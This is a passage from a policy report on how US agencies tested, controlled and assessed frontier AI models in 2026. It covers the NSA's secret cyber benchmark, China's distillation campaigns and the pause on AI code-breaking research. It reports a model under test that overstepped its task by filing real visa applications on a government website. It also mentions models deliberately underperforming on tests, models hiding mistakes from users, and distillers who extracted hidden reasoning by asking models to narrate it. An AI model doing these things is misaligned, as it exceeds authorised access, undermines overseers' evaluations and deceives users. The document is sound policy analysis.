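Supporters of the partnership can reply that customers improve products. A lab may ignore the NSA's published guidance, but it has to meet an agency's requirements to win its contract. Anthropic's experience is evidence of this leverage. The Pentagon's security agency spent 18 months vetting the company for a Top Secret facility clearance before it could support classified projects. In June 2025 Claude also passed the government's strictest cloud security reviews for unclassified data. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test every new Claude model before it goes into use, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests, a condition few private customers could insist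 on.

NSPM-11 would extend these demands by requiring AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines a controllable system as one that people can monitor and correct. Misalignment researchers want much the same thing. The memorandum directed agencies to prioritise research on these qualities and gave the NSA's director, the Pentagon and ODNI until early October 2026 to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work. They may publish those methods only "where appropriate", which limits what independent researchers can learn from them.

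Agencies' buying power has mostly protected the government's side of the arrangement. A clearance covers the people and buildings that handle classified work, and a cloud review covers the service that holds the government's data. Neither necessarily covers the lab's own network. An agency could go further and refuse to buy from any lab whose model weights a leading state intelligence service could steal, or require a lab to disclose every test in which its model deceived the testers. The ultimatum of February 2026, the most forceful use of buying power on record so far, was instead an attempt to remove two limits.

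Such terms are likely to matter more as Congress does not legislate on the subject. George Washington University's *The NSA’s Continued Use of Anthropic* (2026) describes procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman's research on how contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies increasingly set the rules for military AI in place of laws. The Pentagon must write security requirements for its AI suppliers. If these cover the labs' own networks as well as the government's copies of their models, they will be the first real test of whether a buyer can make a lab harder to steal from.

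## May to December 2026: the NSA and ODNI take charge of testing new models

An agency can test a model it buys before using it, and the government also tests some models before their release. Pre-release testing belonged to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, until a June 2026 executive order gave the NSA the main role.

CAISI made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026, bringing the number of large American developers with agreements to five. The centre can examine their models before and after release. Developers may also provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for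 AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Testers need these versions because a model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one, and a thief with the weights could train the refusals away.

The agreements were voluntary, and CAISI had no power to block a release.

### Section 3 of the June order

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on the subject on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He signed a revised version privately on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found little change between the two. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, and the signed order allows up to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. Both versions gave NIST, CAISI's parent body, only a consulting role, but the signed order routes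 that consultation through the Commerce Secretary instead of directly to NIST's director.

Executive Order 14409 put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge, with a deadline of 1 August. Section 3 of the White House text sets out the process:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, meaning a standard set of tests, for "advanced cyber capabilities", and choose the score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
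2. The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

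The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, and the public release may be much later. The arrangement resembles Project Glasswing, except that Anthropic chose the organisations in that project itself, while under the order the government helps to pick the partners. The order sets no criteria for choosing them beyond promoting "secure innovation" and protecting critical infrastructure. Early access is valuable because a company can find the security holes in its own products while its competitors wait. An administration in a dispute with a software maker could leave it out without breaking any rule in the order.

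The process may also give the NSA a strong hacking model up to a month before the makers of the targeted software get it. The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on use and nondisclosure, but does not specify whether the agency may use the model against foreign networks during that time. That depends on terms the developers negotiate, and neither side has published any.

Developers can choose whether to hand over a model, but the NSA director can judge it without their consent, and the agencies need to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Breaking Defense quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, who objected that the decision rests on a benchmark "you can't see or contest". In practice, the NSA needs no permission to test a model that is already on sale or that it already uses, but it can test an unreleased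 model only if the developer cooperates. A developer that doesn't cooperate can therefore avoid the label at least until launch.

### Who takes part

The government has not published a list of participants or of covered models. At the late August conference where he asked for access to all models, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba described many conversations with frontier developers but did not name the companies. DiMolfetta, who reported the remarks, noted that they did not show that the programme was fully running or that any developer had yet supplied a model through it.

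By December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) had reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI of fast progress on the mathematics behind code-breaking, and that the administration had asked them to pause that work. So at least these three companies are sharing sensitive results before publication. It isn't clear whether they do so under the order or in separate private talks.

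"Access" can also mean different things, of which DiMolfetta lists three: using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers, and using it to test classified networks. If the NSA sends its benchmark through the company's service, the company could read the classified questions in its logs. If the agency runs its own copy, the questions stay secret, but the company has to hand over the weights of an unreleased model, which could then be stolen from either place. The order addresses some of this risk by calling for protection against insiders during government access.

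In August the White House told the major developers that the programme would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download. The exclusion is strange because testing before release matters most for these models. A company can add filters to a hosted model or withdraw it if a test finds it dangerous, but nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of people have copied. The reason may be practical, since releasing a model to a few trusted partners makes little sense when it is meant for everyone. The NSA can still download and test an open-weight model on the day it is released, but by then it can only warn people about any dangers it finds.

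### What Senator Warner heard

The best-known result of government testing became public second-hand, when Senator Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, described it at a hearing on 11 June. According to Warner, General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director, had said that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the government's classified systems, "not in weeks, but in hours". Warner was arguing for mandatory tests before release, according to Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. The Economist quoted him accurately a few days later, and social media users then turned the quotation into a claim that Mythos had hacked the NSA.

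That claim was false. The article's author corrected it on 21 June, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems* explains that the break-ins happened during an authorised exercise that combined Mythos with other tools. The original remark is harder to judge. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that the NSA has issued no statement, so the only source on the record is Senator Warner's account of what a general told him in private. An unnamed official later said that Warner had misunderstood.

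The missing details affect how serious the result is. Classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so the testers probably started the model inside, whereas a foreign hacker would first have to get in. It is also unclear how much the human testers contributed, and whether "almost all" means hundreds of systems or a handful that the testers chose. Even the mildest interpretation would be worrying, because a recruited employee or a planted device can give an attacker the same access. But Congress is being asked to legislate based on a one-sentence description of the result, which the agency that holds the data has neither confirmed nor corrected.

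### What a secret benchmark gains and hides

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. Realistic tasks may include working attacks on unrepaired flaws, which would help criminals if published. Published questions also end up in training data, and a model can then score well by remembering the answers. An equally serious risk is that a company that wanted to stay below the threshold could train its model to do badly on the tasks if it knew them in advance.

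Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the test is any good. Suppose it has 50 tasks, and a model is covered if it solves at least 30, or 60 percent. A model that solves 55 percent of such tasks on average should fall short, but by luck it would reach 30 in more than a quarter of runs. A careful tester would run the test many times and publish the spread of scores. Outsiders cannot know whether the NSA repeats the test, or how it treats a model that scores near the threshold.

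They also cannot check whether the NSA applies the same threshold to everyone. The Department of War, to which the NSA belongs, spent much of 2026 in court with Anthropic, and it buys models from Anthropic's competitors. If the NSA covered one company's model but not a similar one from a rival, only people with a clearance could tell whether the reason was a real difference in hacking skill. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and accountability gaps in Trump's new AI executive order* criticises this combination of a classified standard and a final decision by the NSA director.

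The NSA's history is inconclusive about whether to trust it. Outsiders were suspicious of the DES tables, whose design rules were secret, and of the numbers in Dual_EC_DRBG, whose origin was secret. The two cases looked much the same from outside at the time, but the DES tables turned out to be sound, while the Dual_EC_DRBG numbers almost certainly hid a back door.

The NSA could remove much of the doubt without publishing any tasks still in use. It could release the number of tasks, the threshold and how many models exceed it. It could retire old tasks and publish them once the underlying flaws are patched. It could let a few outsiders with clearances inspect the whole benchmark, as it let five experts study the Skipjack cipher in 1993, though they would need longer than the five weeks those experts had. The order allows the agencies to share assessments with researchers "as appropriate",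 so none of this would need a new law. Unclassified tests by CAISI could provide a cross-check if the administration let the centre resume publishing its reviews.

Even a perfect benchmark would measure only hacking. The order would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone design a pathogen, and it does not mention misalignment.

### Help for willing companies

NSPM-11, the memorandum the president signed three days after the order, offers companies something in return for cooperation. Section 4(c) told the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" within 120 days, which meant by 3 October. The White House text lists what the partnerships may include:

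- threat intelligence
- joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems
- help with vetting staff
- research on security that companies cannot do alone
- better physical and network security for data centres
- technical support like that which defence contractors receive

Much of this is help that even a rich lab cannot buy from private firms, especially current knowledge of foreign intelligence services' methods. The final item would extend something like the NSA's free security services to labs without defence contracts. But the word "may" applies to the whole list, so an agency could satisfy section 4(c) with an occasional briefing.

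The government does not appear to have announced any partnership under this section, although the deadline passed two months ago. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the details could be in a classified annex that the same memorandum ordered, due in early September. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) also described secret safety measures under discussion in August, while lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". However, an agency can acknowledge a partnership without revealing what it shares, and the NSA openly advertises its services to defence contractors.

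Any help the labs have received has not been enough. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, cites a Financial Times report of 4 December that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state hackers.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, a day after the partnerships were due, President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its vice chairs are Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson. Fortune reported that the president wanted it to consult widely, including with consumers and religious organisations. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted that CISA was absent. This is odd because the task force is meant to deal with critical infrastructure, which is CISA's main job.

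The force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October. This started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The period ends around 12 February 2027. The force commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

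The force's first case was an accident that Anthropic had disclosed. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. The force responded that developers must disclose these accidents immediately, and that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), it then assigned Michael to design a system for reporting such incidents.

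Michael is the under secretary of war who wrote the memo that justified labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He may design a fair system, but a lab's candid report of a fault could become evidence in another such memo. A lab that expects its report to reach the official who decides on its contracts has a reason to report late, or to describe the incident as narrowly as it can. Other industries deal with this by sending reports to a body that cannot punish the sender. American pilots, for example, report their mistakes to NASA rather than to the aviation regulator.

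In September, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord with the president, which he called "morally binding". It contained four commitments without dates. The most concrete progress so far came in December, when the companies agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams, hire outside auditors and publish plans for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a meeting of independent board members to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among the six.

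Clayton's several jobs also weaken a check in the June order. The NSA director must consult the national cyber director before deciding that a model is covered, and Clayton is also due to become acting national cyber director. The NSA director would then be consulting the head of the intelligence community, which includes the NSA, rather than someone outside it.

### "Rejected or pulled back"

VandeHei also reported on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays their release, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compared this to a secret regulatory regime. His report could be accurate even though the order forbids reading its section 3 as authority for a licensing system.

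VandeHei, a co-founder of Axios, does not name the models, give dates or identify a source for the claim. Constantin, who relayed the story for The Next Web, wrote that the site had not verified it. "Rejected" is also vague. It could mean that officials told a company not to release a model, that they asked for more safeguards first, or that an agency declined to use the model itself.

In one public case, Commerce Department export controls that covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees led the company to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. The department imposed the controls ten days after the president signed an order that said it did not make approval mandatory. That disclaimer limits only what officials can do under section 3. They can still use export controls, procurement rules and the power to exclude suppliers, and a developer asked to wait knows that officials have already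 used all three against a competitor. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in June that the voluntary framework had "mandatory implications".

Others who follow the subject closely seem to share VandeHei's impression. Two days before his report, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval for each release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

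An informal system is fast and can deal with dangers that lawmakers didn't foresee. VandeHei himself thought the cooperation over encryption looked like smart, proactive governance. A company may also prefer a quiet delay to a public ban. But a company that gives in to a private request gets no written decision to appeal, and its competitors never learn what standard it failed to meet. If officials mistakenly delayed a safe model or let a dangerous one through, nobody outside could identify the error.

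The bill that Hashim and colleagues had in mind is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of three serious proposals on frontier AI before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, rather than in an intelligence agency, and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR and the FRONTIER Act would have independent organisations do the testing, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. Only SAFE has sponsors from both parties. Its emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if it passed this winter, the present arrangement would still apply to every model released before the middle of 2028.

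## 2026: judging China's AI, and the warning about distillation

Officials who ask an American company to hold back a model need some idea of how soon a Chinese company could match it. Section 4(e) of NSPM-11, the president's June 2026 memorandum on AI in defence and intelligence, makes such estimates a priority for the Director of National Intelligence, who must collect and analyse information on foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness. The work covers everything from chips and data to finished models, as well as how foreign governments use and regulate AI. The Secretary of State must then draw up a strategy for sharing the findings with allies.

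### How agencies assess a rival's AI

Analysts rarely see a rival's best model, so they piece together partial evidence of several kinds.

The NSA intercepts messages, which might contain an order for chips, a complaint about a failed training run or a planned release date. The messages need careful reading, because an engineer who tells his boss that their new model has caught up with American models may be exaggerating.

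Human sources can explain things that don't appear in messages, such as why a lab abandoned a design or whether the army has asked for a private version. Recruiting them is the CIA's main contribution, though Section 4(e) doesn't name the agency and only tells the director to coordinate with the other intelligence agencies. The CIA set up separate centres for China and technology in October 2021, and in May 2025 it published videos in Mandarin encouraging Chinese officials to contact it. It had earlier suffered heavy losses, with The New York Times reporting in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of its sources between 2010 and 2012.

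The best way to judge a Chinese model is to test it. Anyone can do this when the weights are public, as CAISI does. To test an unreleased model, an agency would have to steal it or find someone willing to hand it over.

Chips and electricity help set an upper limit on the computing a company can put into a training run. That computing is the number of chips, times the operations each can do per second, times the share of that speed they reach in practice, times the length of the run. Suppose a satellite picture and an intercepted order suggest that a company has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. If they run at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, the total is about 3 × 10^25 operations. An analyst can check the estimate against the site's electricity use, which would be about 15 megawatts at 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. But if the analyst could be wrong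 by a factor of two in either direction about both the number of chips and the length of the run, the true total could be from 0.8 × 10^25 to 12 × 10^25. A better training method would also get more ability out of the same computing, and satellite pictures wouldn't show it.

Analysts then have to say how sure they are. Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's standard for analysis, separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that a statement is true, and "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. Confidence, which analysts grade as high, moderate or low, reflects the quality of the evidence. An analyst could judge that a Chinese lab will likely match an American model by spring, but with low confidence because the judgment rests on one untested source.

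### The public assessment

Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes ODNI's annual threat assessment of 18 March 2026, which gives AI far more space than the previous two. ODNI called China "the most capable competitor" to the United States in AI and attributed its fast adoption of the technology to its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships. Beijing aims to replace the United States as the world leader in AI by 2030, according to the account of the assessment in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*.

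Judgments this general are hard to prove wrong, and they do little to help an official decide whether a three-month delay at a lab is acceptable. Politics may also affect what the assessment covers. Defense One noted that the 2026 edition had no meaningful discussion of AI in disinformation and election interference, a subject that drew much comment in 2024, before the Trump administration dismantled government work on it. In May 2025 Gabbard dismissed the two officials who led the National Intelligence Council, which writes the community's main estimates, after the council contradicted the president's claims about a Venezuelan gang. Her office said she was ending politicisation, but whatever the reason, analysts who work on China will have noticed the dismissals.

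### The advisory of 8 September

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and the FBI, is the most detailed official account of how China's AI companies work. The agencies accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges. They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, not a supplement to it.

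| Company | When, according to the agencies | American models it used | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok | Training data for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 listed models, including Claude Fable 5 | Mathematics and programming skills for Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Programming and customer service skills |
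| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | Reasoning and programming skills for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 models | Programming and agent skills for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | Reasoning |

American labs do not offer their services in China, so the companies get access indirectly. Many use "transfer stations", grey-market middlemen who pass on questions and hide where they came from. Others buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, or go through cloud providers and resellers that remove details about the user. If a lab blocks one route, the software automatically switches to another.

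A model's reasoning is the most valuable thing to extract, because it teaches a student model how to reach an answer. Labs usually hide this reasoning, but according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the companies got around this by asking the model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that MiniMax redirected its questions to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, which suggests a standing operation.

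### The evidence

The agencies published conclusions and lists but little that an outsider could check, and some of the details are inconsistent. They say DeepSeek distilled 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But two of the 12 came out after that period, GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. The oldest Claude model on the list, Claude 3.7, came out in February 2025, so DeepSeek could not have used its output to train the original R1, which startled investors in January. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, so the agencies may have meant the later versions and given the wrong end date.

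Moonshot's list seems to count one Google image model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and under its nickname, Nano Banana. It also includes a small model whose weights OpenAI gives away. These slips suggest that nobody checked the lists carefully, but they don't clear either company.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek calculated this cost by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and stated in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

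Some of the better evidence came from the labs. Just Security, an online forum on national security law, reports that in February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which one busy programmer might produce, so a lab can find such a campaign only by noticing what the accounts have in common, such as payment details, timing or subject.

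The agencies' own sources should be most useful for establishing what Beijing knew, but the agencies wrote only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". If they used "likely" as Directive 203 defines it, they left a 20 to 45 percent chance that the government did not know. SecureWorld points out that this was an inference and that the agencies showed no direct evidence of state direction.

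### What the agencies advised

The agencies recommended three immediate actions:

- **Detect.** Look for new accounts that reach their maximum usage at once, and for subscriptions that produce as much traffic as a large company.
- **Alter the answers.** Give suspected distillers subtly different responses, for example with shallower reasoning, so that the data is worth less to them.
- **Share intelligence.** Compare notes with other labs, cloud companies and resellers to spot campaigns spread over several of them.

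Altering answers works best if the suspect doesn't know, so the agencies advised labs not to tell suspected distillers, though labs should tell legitimate researchers. Labs are likely to make mistakes, because Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports that transfer stations also serve Chinese professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. A student mistaken for a distiller would get worse answers and wouldn't know to complain. Distillers would be harder to fool, because they run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, according to the agencies.

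The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects labs when they warn one another about hackers, but it does not count an action as a threat if it only breaks a consumer term of service. To be protected when it shares intelligence about such an action, a lab would have to show something more, such as forged identities.

### The Chinese reply

*US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, urged Washington on 9 September not to make unfounded accusations, though she had not read the specific reports. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the same state newspaper, covers the commerce ministry's longer response. The ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States,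 and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

This reply calls the allegations groundless but also defends the practice as normal, so it is not a denial that the companies distilled American models. The charge of double standards has some merit, since American developers build on Chinese work, as Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. But downloading weights that a Chinese company has published is different from using false accounts to get around a ban.

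### How far behind, and why

Public estimates of how far China's AI lags run from about three months to seven. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public American models on 3 December. Lawfare reports that DeepSeek put its own V4 three to six months behind. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, told a congressional hearing that the usual estimate was about seven months, according to AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in hacking ability.

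The gap in computing power looks much larger. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. China could make up some of the difference with many smaller sites or chips rented abroad. Even so, China is only a few months behind with far less computing power, which needs explaining.

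*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap between American and Chinese AI is narrowing. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they do not direct companies to distill American models. Chinese officials have known of the US complaint since at least July, when Commerce Department officials raised it with them in Chengdu.

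If each of the 16 million exchanges with Claude yielded 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion, about 0.1 percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek says it first trained V3. By that measure, "core" sounds like an exaggeration, but a small amount of good data late in training can have a large effect. In one project that Reuters found, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, built 10,750 training examples from them and used those examples to further train an Alibaba model. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

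If distillation is the main reason the gap is small, the gap should widen as the labs get better at blocking it, which would be a better test. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, suggested in April that it would widen, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Raschka's estimate of a three-month gap came nearly three months after the advisory, so any widening is not yet obvious. That is weak evidence against distillation as the main cause, because companies may still be training on data they collected earlier or may have found new routes.

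Secret sources could help most with what the open estimates leave out. Raschka compared models that anyone can use, but American labs hold stronger ones back, and Chinese labs may too. An agency could learn what DeepSeek has not released, how many smuggled chips China has, or whether a company's engineers think they could manage without Claude.

### The missile gap, Iraq and the Soviet bomb

Secret sources have also misled the agencies. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American officials feared that it would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. In a National Intelligence Estimate of August 1958, the agencies judged that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, after spy satellites had photographed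 much more of the country, the agencies lowered their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the true number was probably about four.

The analysts worked out what Soviet factories could build and assumed that Moscow would build it. They had few photographs to check their estimates against, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged them by boasting. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, generally gave the highest estimates. A chip count has the same weakness, because it shows only what a company could train, not what it has chosen to train.

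The October 2002 estimate on Iraq was wrong even though the agencies graded their confidence in its judgments. They had "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes, and thought it probably had 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agents. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles. Much of the case on biological weapons came from a single Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence controlled and American interrogators had not questioned. Analysts also knew that Iraq had hidden weapons before, so they took missing evidence as a sign that it had hidden them again.

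Analysts could easily repeat that habit with China. An analyst who believes Chinese companies depend on distillation could interpret a drop in suspicious traffic as better concealment, and then no evidence could change the conclusion.

Agencies can also underestimate a rival. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union could have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949. An American aircraft picked up the fallout a few days later, yet a CIA memorandum of 20 September still gave 1953 as the most probable date. The analysts had not known how much Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had taken from the American bomb project. Insider theft or a copied set of model weights could throw off an estimate of China's AI in the same way, and copied weights would close the gap within hours.

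### What an estimate does to a race

Suppose an American lab finds that its new model hides mistakes from users, and fixing this will take three months. If the closest Chinese lab is seven months behind, the American lab will still lead when it finishes. If the gap is three months, the American lab expects the Chinese lab to catch up, and its executives may decide to fix the problem after release. Published estimates of the gap differ enough to change the decision, and an agency that exaggerates China's progress pushes the lab towards the riskier choice.

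Exaggeration can also influence the rival's decisions. The missile gap was one reason the United States had deployed more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1967, and the Soviet Union built past that number within a few years. Officials in Beijing will read American statements about AI in the same way, and those statements are inconsistent. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on 8 September that China can "never get ahead" because it distills American models. Chen and Li cite another remark, reported the same day, that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this".

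An underestimate can start a race as well. Five months after the Soviet test, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb.

A sound estimate calms a race only if people hear and believe it. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes, but he could not publish them without revealing the flights. An official who knows from a source inside a Chinese lab that its next model is late would face the same problem. Jay Clayton, the director who presents the estimate, also chairs the president's AI task force, so outsiders may suspect that the estimate was shaped to fit the policy.

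Good intelligence could also support an agreement to limit AI. The 1972 arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on "national technical means", mainly satellites, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's. Satellites can see large data centres, and a site with 100,000 chips would draw around 150 megawatts at the rate used earlier. A site with 10,000 chips would be much easier to hide among factories. Distillation would be even harder to police, since it needs fewer chips and its traffic looks like ordinary questions. Inspectors might need a human source to tell them where to look, and the intelligence agency would then have to decide whether enforcing the agreement was worth exposing that source.

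## October to December 2026: the pause on AI code-breaking research

Estimating China's progress became more urgent in the autumn of 2026, after American labs found that their unreleased models could discover weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption. The NSA asked the labs to stop looking for more such weaknesses, and at least three largely did.

### What encryption rests on

A cipher such as DES, or the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) that replaced it, uses the same key to scramble and unscramble a message. Two people who have never met need a secure way to agree on that key. Public-key cryptography solves this by giving each of them a pair of linked keys, one to publish and one to keep secret. Browsers use it whenever they open a secure web page. Digital signatures use the same idea to let a computer check that a software update came from its maker.

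The two keys are linked by a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. In the RSA system, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone can multiply 61 by 53 to get 3,233, but recovering the two primes from the product means searching for them, and a typical RSA product has 617 digits. Elliptic-curve systems use curves like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG. One computer picks a secret number a and sends the point aP, and the other picks b and sends bP. Each multiplies the point it receives by its own number, so both get abP and use it to make their shared key. An eavesdropper sees aP and bP but has no practical way to find a or b.

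Nobody has proved that these calculations are hard to undo, but cryptographers trust them because decades of attempts to undo them quickly have failed. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could undo both quickly. No such machine exists yet, but a spy can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it if one is built.

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. The two main ones, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rest on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. A related problem is to solve hundreds of simple equations with hundreds of unknowns. This is routine for a computer when the equations are exact, but nobody knows a fast method once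 each equation contains a small random error. To keep the keys short, the standards use equations with a repeating pattern, which an attacker might be able to exploit.

### The results Anthropic published in July

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes two attacks that the company's Mythos Preview model found. One was on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review and that NIST was considering as an additional standard. A group of Mythos agents, working with a researcher who was not a lattice specialist, found an unexploited symmetry in HAWK's lattice in about 60 hours. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to regain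 their intended strength, and short keys were much of HAWK's appeal.

The other attack was on a weakened form of AES. With a 128-bit key, AES has 10 rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin it has. Mythos sped up the best known attack of its type on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack still requires the target to encrypt 2^105 (about 4 × 10^31) messages of the attacker's choosing. CyberScoop's *Here’s what Anthropic found when it turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms* calls it purely theoretical.

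Each result cost about $100,000 in computing. At first Mythos did not seriously try to attack AES because it considered improvement impossible, and a researcher had to keep prompting it to look for new ideas. It then found the attack in about a week, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct.

No software in use had to change. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, gave the government advance copies and published the methods. It also hoped to start a discussion about what researchers should do if a model broke a system that people rely on. The labs and the government had to settle that question in private within a few months.

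### Private reports and a request to stop

VandeHei of Axios reported that the labs' talks with the NSA and CAISI began in the summer. According to Constantin's summary of his account, the labs had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

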